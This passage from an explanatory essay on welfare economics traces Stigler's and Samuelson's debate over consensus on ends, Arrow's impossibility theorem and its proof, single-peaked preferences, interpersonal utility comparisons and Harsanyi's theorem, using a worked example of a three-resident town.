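These weights produce the same rankings that left the town without an answer before. The residents agree fully on the ends and the facts, but the town still has no answer because they disagree on how much of one end to give up for another.

The lists of agreed ends that economists offered have the same gap. Milton Friedman, Stigler's lifelong friend, wrote in 1948 that most economists shared the objectives of "political freedom, economic efficiency, and substantial equality of economic power". Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance, thought everyone wanted taxes that promote high employment and stable prices. These goals are reasonable, but they can conflict. A tax on large fortunes may increase equality but reduce efficiency, and tighter economic policy may steady prices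 but put people out of work. The lists don't specify how much of one goal to give up for another. The American officials who adopted a distributional weight in 2023 and those who revoked it in 2025 could all have signed a statement in favour of prosperity and help for the poor, but they disagreed about the value of *e*.

Stigler may have meant the word "organized" to fill this gap. If a society's ends are already ranked by priority, anyone who knows the ranking knows how to trade one end against another. But the argument from social breakdown can't support a claim nearly that strong, because a society can survive for centuries while its members quarrel over priorities, as people in democracies appear to do constantly. Stigler needed to show a consensus detailed enough to guide policy, but his evidence supports at most a broad agreement that prevents civil war. Schliesser points out that Stigler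 never analysed the difference between fundamental and lesser values, a distinction this part of his argument depends on.

A broad consensus is more useful for ruling policies out. Nearly everyone rejects paying thieves to stay at home and would reject selling orphans to the highest bidder, whatever that did for national income. An adviser who knows this can drop such options before calculating anything, but the consensus does not rule out the clinic, the park or the road.

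Stigler later offered a different kind of evidence in a 1948 review of Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis*. He wrote that when economists argue freely about policy, they almost always disagree about how the economy works and hardly ever about goals. Friedman said much the same of "disinterested citizens" in 1953. For example, he thought both sides of the minimum wage debate wanted everyone to earn a living wage but disagreed about whether a legal minimum would achieve that or put the poorest out of work.

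Some disputes are like that, and the point is a useful corrective to Robbins's talk of blood. But economists share a training and, for the most part, a social position, so their agreement tells us little about anyone else's. Friedman's restriction to disinterested people similarly limits whose agreement counts. Landowners and bread buyers were not disinterested in the Corn Laws, and a count of opinions that left out both would have missed most of the quarrel. People who agree on a phrase like "a living wage" may also disagree about how many job losses they would accept to raise the pay of those who stay employed.

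### Agreement on a bad end

A society may also agree, clearly and in detail, on something wicked. As with Robbins's point about total satisfaction, an economist who proved that a society wanted to keep a minority in servitude would not have shown that anyone ought to help it do so.

Stigler could answer that he offered a way of studying ends, not of justifying them. That answer protects his argument, but the argument then no longer leads to unconditional advice. An adviser who reports that a policy serves the ends most people hold is making a recommendation of the form "if you want this, do that", which Robbins had always allowed. Stigler added the view that the ends in the "if" should be those people share as members of a society, and he thought the tastes they reveal as shoppers were a poor guide to those ends.

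Stigler's footnote also implies that an economist who opposed slavery in a society that approved of it would be acting as a reformer and no longer as a scientist. A colleague who worked out how to run the plantations more efficiently would still count as a scientist. It is hard to see why only the first economist should count as having taken a side.

Appeals to consensus need not favour the existing order, however. In 1944, a year after Stigler's article, the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal published *An American Dilemma*, a study of race relations in the United States. As Cherrier and Fleury explain, he started from the democratic ideals that Americans professed, which he called the American creed, and showed that segregation was incompatible with them. Broad agreement on ends was enough to judge segregation, because the practice was so far out of line with those ideals that no fine weighing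 was necessary. But the method depends on what the creed contains. If Americans had professed inequality, Myrdal would have had to argue that they were wrong, which he could not have done by reporting what they believed.

### Samuelson's reply

Samuelson answered in the same journal later in 1943. He corrected some technical mistakes in Stigler's examples, but mainly argued that Stigler had attacked a bigger claim than anyone was making. The new welfare economics covers only "a limited set of pairs of situations", he wrote, and for those pairs an economist can say which would be better if we had the choice. It rests on two assumptions that he called "relatively mild": that more goods are better than fewer, and that individual tastes count, meaning that a change is better if everyone is better off.

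Samuelson was right about the scope, since a method that ranks a few pairs of situations is no worse for leaving the others unranked. Stigler's remarks about avoiding value judgments also do not fit an economist who lists his own in a sentence. But by listing them, Samuelson conceded the first step of Stigler's argument. Both assumptions are about what is better, so both are ends or depend on ends, and calling them mild means that hardly anyone would object to them. Samuelson made this appeal to agreement explicit in 1947, when he wrote that "extremely divergent schools of thought" more or less tacitly accept the usual values. He and Stigler both relied on a consensus, but they disagreed about how large a consensus an economist may assume.

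The two assumptions can also conflict. Suppose a scheme gives everyone in a town more goods, but by a method they all find so degrading that they feel worse off. Economists avoid the conflict by supposing that people care only about the goods they themselves receive, but Stigler chose the theft case because people care about more than that.

Samuelson could have made a better defence. If taxpayers hate living in a town that pays thieves, the scheme makes them worse off by their own preferences, so it is not a Pareto improvement. On this view, Stigler's objection works against economists who count only goods, but not against the Pareto criterion itself. His consensus could then be restated as a fact about a profile of individual preferences, in which nearly everyone ranks a society without paid thieves above one with them.

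But "nearly everyone" leaves out the thieves, who would rather have the money. Refusing to pay them is therefore not a Pareto improvement over paying them, and the criterion ranks neither policy above the other. Stigler can choose between the policies because his consensus requires only that no large share of the population actively dissent, so somebody has already decided that the thieves' objection may be set aside. Most people would agree with that decision, but they would agree less readily to set aside the objections of the landowners under the Corn Laws. A theory of consensus needs to explain how large or how respectable a group has to be before its dissent counts.

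Schliesser says that Samuelson's reply seems to have ended the debate among economists for several decades. But Samuelson soon moved towards Stigler's view on the practical question. In 1947 he wrote that the new welfare economics was supposed to show whether Britain should have repealed the Corn Laws, but gave no real guidance. In a review the following year, Stigler called the field "one of the less fertile areas that modern economists till" and complained that nobody had yet applied its technique to a real problem of current policy.

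### Looking for the consensus

Other economists shared Stigler's view that the profession should study what people value. Bergson, whom he would have counted among his opponents, had written in 1938 that finding out a community's prevailing values was "a proper and necessary task for the economist". In 1943 the American economist Howard Bowen studied how a government might learn what public services its citizens want. He found that majority votes come close to the best level of spending under some conditions but are often unreliable, and recommended polls, questionnaires and interviews instead. Bowen was measuring what individuals would give up for a public service, which is closer to adding up tastes than to discovering a moral consensus, but his methods show what an applied ethics might have looked like.

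Few economists took it up. According to Schliesser, they assumed the consensus existed and went on to questions of means. Stigler did not take it up either. Levy and Peart, in *Stigler, George Joseph (1911–1991)*, describe him as later espousing the orthodoxy he had at first challenged. In his 1980 lectures *Economics or Ethics?*, he classed as preaching even Adam Smith's remark that kings who debased the coinage had "defrauded" their creditors.

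After the war it became harder to assume a consensus. Cherrier and Fleury describe how, as the Cold War began, politicians and natural scientists accused economists of bringing their own ideology into government, and government planning came to look like a Soviet practice. An economist who said that his advice rested on values all Americans shared could now expect to be asked whose values they were. Some economists from different political camps looked for the answer in the choices of individual citizens. James Buchanan wrote in 1949 that the state has "no ends other than those of its individual members". Arrow rejected the idea of society as an organism with its own purposes as "mysticism", and Samuelson later dismissed talk of a "mystical collective mind".

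None of this affects what Stigler meant by "collective". He meant a consensus among individuals about what their society should be like, which does not require a group mind. But he left open how to establish what they agree on, and what to do where they disagree. If economists could find an acceptable rule for turning any profile of individual preferences into a social ordering, they would not need a consensus on ends, and could reply to their critics that the values behind a policy were the citizens' own.

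## Social welfare functions and Arrow's theorem

Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, the Harvard side of the new welfare economics, did not look for such a rule. They assumed that somebody already had an ethical view about which states of society are better, and worked out what that view implied for economic policy. Bergson (1938), in *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics*, introduced a function that gives every possible state of an economy a number, with higher numbers for better states. Samuelson developed it in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). If the ethical view respects people's own preferences, the function takes the form

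*W* = *W*(*u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>n</sub>),

where *u*<sub>1</sub> is the first person's utility, *u*<sub>n</sub> is the last person's, and *W* rises whenever someone is better off and no one is worse off. Economists call this a social welfare function.

The shape of *W* expresses the ethical view. Suppose Ana's and Ben's utilities equal the number of loaves each has. Division P gives Ana nine loaves and Ben two, and division Q gives them five each. An observer who wants the largest total adds their utilities and prefers P, by 11 to 10. An observer who cares most about whoever has least compares the smaller utility in each division and prefers Q, by 5 to 2. Samuelson did not choose between such views. He wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible", and suggested it might belong to a benevolent despot, a misanthrope or God.

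The utilities can still be ordinal. If we replace Ana's 9 and 5 by their square roots, 3 and about 2.2, the new numbers represent the same preferences, but Q now has the higher total, about 7.2 to 5. The first observer can correct for this by squaring Ana's number before adding, which puts P ahead again by 11 to 10. When the town compared projects by total utility, rescaling Ana's numbers changed the winner because the formula stayed the same. Here the observer starts with a ranking of the divisions and the formula only describes it, so new numbers require a new formula.

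A complete *W* also settles a question Hicks had left open, how to choose among the indefinitely many Pareto optima, because it includes the observer's view of how to share things out. Bergson contrasted this with the approach of the Cambridge economists Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, who measured a community's welfare by its total satisfaction. He thought that facts about satisfaction could not settle how to divide income without a value judgment. But he and Samuelson did not say whose judgment an official should use. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, defend the function against its critics but concede that it was useless for policy decisions, because its shape was unspecified beyond the Pareto principle.

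### Arrow's question

Kenneth Arrow asked whether citizens' preferences could supply the missing view. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he looked for an aggregation rule that turns every profile into a social ordering and meets a few modest conditions. He also called this rule a social welfare function, although Bergson's function expresses one ethical view and Arrow's is a procedure for producing a ranking from whatever views people hold.

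Majority voting is an obvious candidate. In the town, the clinic beats the park with votes from Ana and Cy, the park beats the road with votes from Ana and Ben, and the road beats the clinic with votes from Ben and Cy, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

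A cycle lets whoever sets the agenda choose the result, even if all three residents vote sincerely. If the chair first puts the clinic against the park and then the winner against the road, the town gets the road. Starting with the park against the road gives it the clinic, and starting with the road against the clinic gives it the park.

Only 12 of the 216 profiles without ties produce a cycle, so a supporter of majority voting could treat cycles as rare accidents, though they become more common as the number of options grows. Arrow's theorem is important because it also covers every other rule.

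### The conditions

Arrow revised his conditions in 1963, and most economists now use this version.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule produces a social ordering for every possible profile. |
| Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ordering ranks it higher. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The social ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. |
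| No dictator | There is no one whose strict preferences the social ordering follows in every profile. |

Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so with three residents the rule must handle 2,197 profiles. For each profile, it must produce a complete ordering without cycles. Independence means, for example, that Ben cannot change the town's ranking of the clinic and the park just by changing his mind about the road. Majority voting meets every condition except the first, because it produces a cycle for some profiles.

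According to Arrow's theorem, no rule meets all four conditions when a finite group of two or more people has at least three options. With only two options, majority voting meets them all.

### The proof

The standard proof that the first three conditions produce a dictator uses decisive groups. A group is decisive for the clinic over the park if the town ranks the clinic above the park whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them.

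The first step shows that a group that gets its way on one pair when everyone outside it disagrees is decisive on every pair. Suppose a group gets its way on the clinic over the park when all outsiders prefer the park. Suppose also that its members rank the projects clinic, park, road, while the outsiders put the park first and rank the clinic and the road however they like.

- The group gets its way, so the town ranks the clinic above the park.
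- Everyone prefers the park to the road, so by the Pareto condition the town ranks the park above the road.
- The town's ranking has no cycles, so it puts the clinic above the road.

This result holds however the outsiders rank the clinic and the road. By independence, the town's ranking of those two depends only on how individuals rank them. The group is therefore decisive for the clinic over the road.

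We can use a similar profile to replace the first project in the pair. Suppose the members rank road, clinic, park, while the outsiders put the clinic last and rank the other two however they like. Everyone prefers the road to the clinic, and the group is decisive for the clinic over the park, so the town ranks the road above the park. The group is therefore decisive on that pair too. Repeating these two moves shows that it is decisive on all six ordered pairs. If there are more than three options, the same moves extend the result to the others one at a time.

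The second step shows that a decisive group with at least two members contains a smaller decisive group. All the residents together are decisive by the Pareto condition. Suppose we split any decisive group with at least two members into two parts. The first part has Ana's ranking from the town (clinic, park, road), the second has Ben's (park, road, clinic), and any outsiders have Cy's (road, clinic, park). Both parts prefer the park to the road, so the town ranks the park above the road. The town then either ranks the clinic above the road or does not.

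- If the town ranks the clinic above the road, the first part has got its way against everyone else, because everyone else prefers the road.
- If it does not, the road is at least level with the clinic. The park is above the road, so it is also above the clinic. Only the second part prefers the park to the clinic, so the second part has got its way against everyone else.

Either way, a smaller group has won on one pair against all opposition, so by the first step it is decisive on every pair. We can keep splitting the decisive group until it contains only one person, who is then a dictator.

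### Giving up a condition

The simplest way to escape Arrow's result is to allow a dictator. Copying Ana's ranking always produces a consistent ordering and meets the other conditions, but it gives Ben and Cy no say. Arrow uses "dictator" in a technical sense, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical committee of three on which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. Under majority voting he is always on the winning side, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows others. If every profile were possible, Zelig would sometimes disagree with both colleagues and lose, so he would not be a dictator.

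Relaxing the demand for an ordering helps less than one might expect. Suppose the town ranks one project above another only if every resident strictly prefers it, and otherwise treats them as level. This rule never produces a cycle of strict preferences and has no dictator, but it leaves all three of the town's projects level, as the Pareto criterion did. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that every rule of this kind creates an oligarchy. The town adopts any strict preference that all the oligarchs share, and any one of them can stop the town from ranking an option above one he strictly prefers. James Buchanan objected that a society is not a person and need not have consistent preferences. Arrow answered in 1963 that a consistent ordering keeps the final choice from depending on the order of the votes, the dependence that gave the chair power over the town.

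Few people would give up the Pareto condition to make it possible to combine preferences. A fixed custom that always ranks the road first, the park second and the clinic third meets the other conditions, but it ignores what residents want. In 1970, however, Amartya Sen gave a reason to think that even unanimous preferences should sometimes not prevail. In his example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man may decide about his own reading, nobody reading ranks above the prude reading, and the lewd man reading ranks above nobody reading. But both men prefer the prude reading to the lewd man reading, so respecting that shared preference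 creates a cycle. Weakening the Pareto condition can protect private choices, but it sometimes means refusing people what they all want.

Critics have questioned the independence condition most. Without it, the town can use the Borda count, which gives each project points for its place in each ranking. Suppose the town also considers a library, and awards from four points for first place down to one for last. Ana ranks clinic, park, road, library, while Ben and Cy both rank park, clinic, road, library. The park beats the clinic by 11 points to 10. If Ana now moves the park to the bottom of her list, the clinic wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed which of the two they prefer.

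Ana therefore has a reason to misstate her ranking. When critics complained about this, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. Keeping independence would stop residents from changing how two projects rank against each other by moving a third, but it would not prevent all such tactics, since a chair can still exploit a majority cycle.

Arrow defended independence in part by arguing that society can observe preferences only among the available options. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected that "irrelevant" options are often available. Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 US presidential election, so voters' opinions of him were as easy to observe as their opinions of George W. Bush and Al Gore. Independence would still exclude their opinions of Nader from any comparison of Bush with Gore.

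Independence also excludes some information about fairness. In an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and someone proposes that Bob give Ann one of each. Whether either of them would prefer the other's starting basket seems relevant. But swapping the baskets is a third option, so under independence the rule cannot use this information.

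Restricting the domain is reasonable when some preferences will not arise. If the options are ways of dividing a pie and everyone is selfish, the rule does not have to handle people who want less pie. But selfishness does not prevent cycles. Suppose three people vote on how to divide £90.

| Division | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £60 | £30 | £0 |
| Second | £0 | £60 | £30 |
| Third | £30 | £0 | £60 |

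Ben and Cy prefer the second division to the first, Ana and Cy prefer the third to the second, and Ana and Ben prefer the first to the third. Versions of Arrow's theorem hold for many of the restricted sets of preferences that economists normally assume.

People could also report more than a ranking. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that a rule can meet Arrow's other conditions if people grade each option, say as good, acceptable or poor, and the rule ranks options by their median grade. But people must use the grades in much the same way. If one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", the grades may contain no more usable information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies. Information about how much each person gains also changes the problem, provided someone can compare gains between people.

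### Agreement on a line

A different restriction on preferences does remove the cycle. Suppose Cy changes his ranking to road, park, clinic, while Ana and Ben keep theirs.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | park | road |
| Ben | park | road | clinic |
| Cy | road | park | clinic |

The park now beats the clinic with votes from Ben and Cy, and it beats the road with votes from Ana and Ben. The road beats the clinic with votes from Ben and Cy. Majority voting ranks the park first, the road second and the clinic third, and the chair can no longer choose the result by changing the order of the votes.

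The cycle has disappeared because all three rankings fit on one line. Suppose the residents care only about how much the town spends, and the line runs from the clinic, the cheapest project, through the park to the road, the most expensive. Each resident has a favourite point on this line and likes projects less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Ana wants to spend little, Cy wants to spend a lot, and Ben wants something in between but would rather overspend than underspend.

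No arrangement of the three projects on a line makes all the original rankings single-peaked. If preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle of three options last, because their preference would then fall and rise again along the line. But Ana put the road last, Ben the clinic and Cy the park, so no project could go in the middle. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, suggests checking this as an exercise. Once Cy moves the park up to second place, nobody ranks it last, so it can go in the middle.

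Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always produces an ordering if the number of voters is odd and everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line. The median voter, here Ben, has as many voters' favourites to his left as to his right, and his favourite wins. Any option to the left of it loses because Ben and everyone further right vote against that option, and any option to the right loses because Ben and everyone further left do. The town's ranking also matches Ben's completely in this profile, but he is not a dictator, because in other profiles someone else is the median voter.

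With an even number of voters, majority voting can fail to produce an ordering. If Cy doesn't vote, the clinic ties with both the park and the road, although Ana and Ben both prefer the park to the road. The social ranking then treats the clinic as equal to two projects that are not equal to each other. In 1980, Hervé Moulin proposed adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. This restores an ordering, but someone has to choose the phantom's ranking.

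In both Black's theorem and Stigler's argument, citizens can pursue a common objective because their views have something in common, and a better formula for combining preferences could not replace that. Arrow also discussed similarity among people's values as a basis for judgments about social welfare.

But Black needs a different kind of agreement from the one Stigler described. Ana, Ben and Cy disagree about how much the town should spend. They agree only that the projects differ mainly in cost, and on their order from cheapest to most expensive. When they instead agreed that the town should seek health, green space and easier travel but weighted these ends differently, their rankings formed a cycle. So agreement on ends neither guarantees a majority ordering nor is required for one.

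Agreement on a single order is also fragile. If residents care about a project's location as well as its cost, there may no longer be one order of the projects that suits everyone. Christian List and colleagues published evidence in 2013 that discussion can sometimes bring people's rankings closer to fitting a single order. Even when single-peaked preferences produce a clear winner, it may be a bad policy. For example, a town's preferences can be perfectly single-peaked when its residents disagree only about how harshly to treat a minority.

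### The dispute over Bergson's and Samuelson's function

Arrow believed that his theorem also ruled out Bergson and Samuelson's social welfare function, which Samuelson denied for the rest of his career. Igersheim (2019), in *The Death of Welfare Economics*, traces the argument over more than fifty years and finds that Arrow seemed to soften his position in the early 1980s.

Ian Little, the Oxford economist who had criticised compensation tests, made the first important objection in 1952. He argued that if people's tastes change, we may expect a new social ordering, but we have no reason to demand that it correspond to the old one in any particular way: "We have, so to speak, a new world and a new order". In 1954, Bergson also denied that the theorem applied to welfare economics. He objected to the claim that economists could compare people without ethical premises, but not to the comparisons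 themselves.

In 1967 Samuelson wrote that Bergson's function needs only one of the 2,197 possible patterns of preferences, or profiles, the one that people actually have, whereas Arrow's rule has to handle them all. But he added that this one pattern "could be any one". Sen replied in 1977 that a method which works for any profile has an unrestricted domain. Samuelson's actual objection was to any condition that links the social ordering in one profile to the ordering in another, as independence does. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree with Sen and call the argument about the number of profiles a red herring.

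In 1976, before Sen published that reply, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, tried to answer Samuelson on his own terms by proving theorems about a single profile. Independence restricts nothing when there is no second profile to compare, so they replaced it with a condition called neutrality. Neutrality requires society to treat two pairs of options alike if the same people favour the first option over the second in both pairs. They also assumed that people's preferences vary enough for every possible pattern of rankings of three options to appear somewhere in the profile. Parks concluded that Bergson's function must either compare people's utilities or be dictatorial.

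For two people, the proof takes a few lines. Start from any state, and consider all the states that Ana likes better and Ben likes less. Ana favours every one of these over the starting state and Ben opposes every one, so neutrality requires society to rank them all above it or all below it. They cannot all be level with it, since some of them are better than others for both people, and the Pareto condition ranks those. If they are all above, Ana gets her way whenever she and Ben disagree, and if they are all below, Ben does. (Aanund Hylland later pointed out that a "dictator" in a single profile may simply be someone who happens to be on the winning side of every issue.)

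Samuelson replied in 1977 that neutrality assumed almost everything the theorem set out to prove. Suppose there are ten loaves and Ana has all of them. Most people would approve of giving one to Ben, although Ana objects. Now suppose Ben has nine loaves and Ana has one. Ben wants her last loaf and Ana wants to keep it, so their preferences follow the same pattern as before. Neutrality therefore requires anyone who approved of the first transfer to approve of this one. Samuelson used a similar example about chocolate, and wrote that one need not be "a doctrinaire egalitarian" to be speechless at such a requirement.

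This is a good objection to neutrality, but it also affects Arrow's theorem. Independence alone lets society treat the two transfers differently, because it applies to each pair of options separately. But the first step of Arrow's proof shows that a group that gets its way on one pair gets its way on every pair. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that this is a neutrality claim, which Arrow derives from his conditions rather than assumes. They criticise Samuelson for rejecting neutrality while praising independence, as though the two were barely related.

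Samuelson also sketched a function that was not dictatorial and did not compare utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin work out a similar one precisely, using ideas that Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler published in 1978. Their function uses a reference bundle of goods, say ten loaves and ten cheeses. For each person, there is a fraction of this bundle that they would consider exactly as good as what they have. The score of a division is the lowest of these fractions.

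In the invented figures below, Ana prefers division X and Ben prefers division Y. In the last two rows, Ana's tastes have changed, but she still prefers X.

| | Ana's share is worth | Ben's share is worth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division X | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Division Y | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Division X, after Ana's tastes change | 29% | 30% | 29% |
| Division Y, after Ana's tastes change | 20% | 33% | 20% |

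At first Y has the higher score, because Ben is worse off than Ana in both divisions and Y is better for him. After the change, X has the higher score, because Y would leave Ana much worse off than Ben. Neither of them has changed which division they prefer, so the function violates independence. It does so for an understandable reason, just as Little had said an ethical ordering might.

The function needs only each person's preferences, since it measures Ana's position by the share of the reference bundle she would consider as good as her own, not by how much pleasure she gets from it. It still compares people, but by their positions rather than their feelings. Fleurbaey and Mongin think this explains why Bergson and Samuelson could insist both that welfare economics needs comparisons between people and that ordinal preferences are enough, although Samuelson sometimes wrote as if he meant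 comparisons of utility.

Bergson's and Samuelson's function remains possible under Arrow's theorem, but an observer who wants a complete ordering for every profile, and who respects unanimity without always siding with one person, must use information that independence excludes. The observer must also make choices that citizens' rankings do not determine. In Fleurbaey and Mongin's example, priority goes to whoever is worst off, and choosing a reference bundle with more bread and less cheese can change who that is. Bergson wrote in 1966 that a "rule of equity" defines social welfare where the distribution of income is concerned, but he did not say where a society should get one.

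## Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Applying a rule of equity requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss, but rankings do not show how large either is. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy keep the rankings that produced a majority cycle, but the town also has a cardinal utility for each project.

| Resident | Clinic | Park | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 9 |
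| Cy | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 19 |

Totals can always be ranked, so the cycle disappears and the road wins. It wins largely because Ben prefers the park only slightly, which his ranking does not show.

But cardinal utilities have no fixed unit, so we can multiply all of Ana's numbers by three without changing her preferences. The clinic then wins with 36, against 22 and 19 for the other two options. If we also multiply Ben's numbers by three, the park wins with 42, against 37 for the road and 36 for the clinic.

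### Which rescalings matter

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen restated Arrow's problem to allow comparisons between people, by having the aggregation rule start from everyone's utility numbers instead of their rankings. He also required the rule to produce the same social ordering from any two tables of numbers that carry the same information. Whether two tables carry the same information depends on what we think the numbers mean. List's *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002) sets out the main possibilities.

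| What the numbers mean | Changes that keep the information the same | What we can compare between people | Can a rule meet Arrow's conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | Any change that keeps each person's order | Nothing | No |
| Cardinal, not comparable | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Nothing | No |
| Cardinal, comparable gains | One multiplier for everyone, a separate constant for each person | Whose gain is larger | Yes |
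| Order only, comparable levels | One order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Who is better off | Yes |
| Cardinal, comparable gains and levels | One multiplier and one constant for everyone | Both | Yes |
| Order only, with a shared zero | Any change that keeps each person's order and leaves zero at zero | Who is above or below zero | Yes |

Cardinal utility records how strongly Ana prefers the clinic to the park, but it makes no difference by itself because of Arrow's independence condition. In Sen's version, this condition lets the social ranking of two projects depend only on the residents' numbers for those two. Ana's numbers for the clinic and the park are 10 and 4. If we divide them by 6 and add 1/3, they become 2 and 1. We can turn any two numbers into any other two with the same order in this way, so the numbers show only that Ana prefers the clinic. We can measure the strength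 of her preference only against a third project, which independence excludes. The rule can therefore use only rankings, and Arrow's proof applies.

A shared zero, which might mark the point where pleasure turns into pain, is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. For example, the town could rank projects by how many residents each would leave above zero, and use Ana's ranking to break ties. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, and Ana is not a dictator because the count can overrule her. But those conditions are a minimum, so a rule that meets them may still be a bad one, and Ben and Cy would probably think this one unfair.

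### Totals and the worst off

If gains are comparable, it makes sense to add utilities. The order of the totals stays the same if we add a constant to all of Ana's numbers, which raises every project's total by the same amount, or multiply everyone's numbers by the same factor, which multiplies every total by that factor. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that utilitarians, who want the largest total, need comparable gains but not comparable levels. To apply the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which favours whoever is worst off, we must compare levels to find out who that is, but we don't need to compare gains.

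Suppose Ana has 10 and Ben has 1 in outcome F, while Ana has 5 and Ben has 4 in outcome G. As with the two divisions of loaves, one outcome (F) has the larger total and the other (G) is better for the worst off. The table shows how rescaling affects each verdict.

| Numbers for Ana and Ben | Outcome F | Outcome G | Larger total | Better for the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 10 and 1 | 5 and 4 | F | G |
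| With 5 added to Ben's | 10 and 6 | 5 and 9 | F | F |
| Square roots of everyone's | 3.16 and 1 | 2.24 and 2 | G | G |

Adding 5 to Ben's numbers leaves every gain and loss the same, so F still has the larger total. But it changes how Ben's position compares with Ana's. Taking the square root of everyone's numbers preserves who is better off than whom, so G is still better for the worst off. But it shrinks Ana's gain from F more than it shrinks Ben's loss.

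The maximin principle alone can't rank the town's projects, because each leaves somebody at zero. The usual tie-break is to compare the second worst-off person under each project. That person has 6 with the clinic, 4 with the park and 9 with the road, so the road wins again, provided the residents' levels are comparable.

Harsanyi adds that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and comparable levels must accept comparable gains too. Suppose Ana with the road is exactly as well off as Ben with the clinic, and Ana with the clinic is as well off as Ben with the park. Then Ana gains as much from replacing the road with the clinic as Ben gains from replacing the clinic with the park. That gives them a common unit for measuring all their other gains.

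Some theories avoid utility. In his later work Rawls identified the worst off as those with the fewest "primary goods", such as income and opportunities. List observes that people's incomes and access to health care are easy to compare in principle, but that these comparisons may not be the ones that matter morally. For example, a man who needs a wheelchair may have the same income as his neighbour but much less to live on after paying for the wheelchair.

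### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-born economist who later shared a Nobel prize for game theory, thought that Bergson and Samuelson had left the social welfare function too open. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he described their function as having a form "freely chosen" according to one's own values. He found that a few premises about risk restrict that form severely. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them for a fixed population:

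1. Each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. The value of a gamble to a person is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The social ranking of gambles obeys the same theory.
3. If a gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good socially, and if it is also better for someone, it is socially better.

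None of these premises mentions adding utilities or comparing people. But together they imply that the social value of an outcome is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

*W* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub>,

where *u*<sub>1</sub> is the first person's utility and *a*<sub>1</sub> is a fixed positive weight. The proof runs roughly as follows.

- If two gambles give every person the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is society by the third premise. The social value of a gamble therefore depends only on the list of people's expected utilities.
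- Suppose a coin toss decides between two gambles. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between what the two gambles offer, and by the second premise the social value is halfway too. The same reasoning works for any other odds.
- The social value therefore changes at a constant rate as we move in a straight line from one list of utilities to another. This means that an extra unit for Ana always adds the same amount, however much she and everyone else already have. That amount is her weight.
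- The weights can all be positive, because the third premise makes it an improvement to help someone at nobody's expense.

A planner who puts the worst off first violates the premises. For example, a coin toss might give either Ana or Ben a utility of 10 and the other zero, while the alternative gives each of them 4 for certain. Both prefer the toss because it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. But the planner values every outcome by its lowest utility. If she averages these values, the toss is worth zero and the certain outcome is worth 4, so she rejects the toss even though both Ana and Ben prefer it.

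She can reply, however, that although Ana and Ben each hope to win, one of them is sure to end up with nothing, and the planner may care about that inequality even if neither of them does. Someone who thinks equality of well-being matters in itself therefore has grounds to reject the third premise. In 1967 the American economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, and society is indifferent about which of them gets it. Under expected utility theory, society must then be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the kidney to the first patient. Many people would say that the toss is fairer because it gives both patients a chance.

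Even if we accept all the premises, they do not determine the weights. With equal weights on the town's original numbers, the road wins. If Ana's weight is three, the clinic wins, and if Ana's and Ben's are both three, the park wins, just as when we rescaled their utilities. All these rules satisfy the theorem, so Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls them "weighted utilitarian" rules. Requiring equal weights for the sake of impartiality does not solve the problem, because a weight of one on Ana's tripled numbers has the same effect as a weight of three on the originals. Equal weights treat people equally only if their utilities already share a unit. Under Harsanyi's theorem, a planner should add utilities, but doing so still requires the comparison between people that Robbins had excluded from science.

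### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Sen and Weymark also questioned whether Harsanyi's sum of utilities measures total welfare. The utilities represent how people rank gambles, and those rankings may reflect people's caution as well as how good the outcomes are for them.

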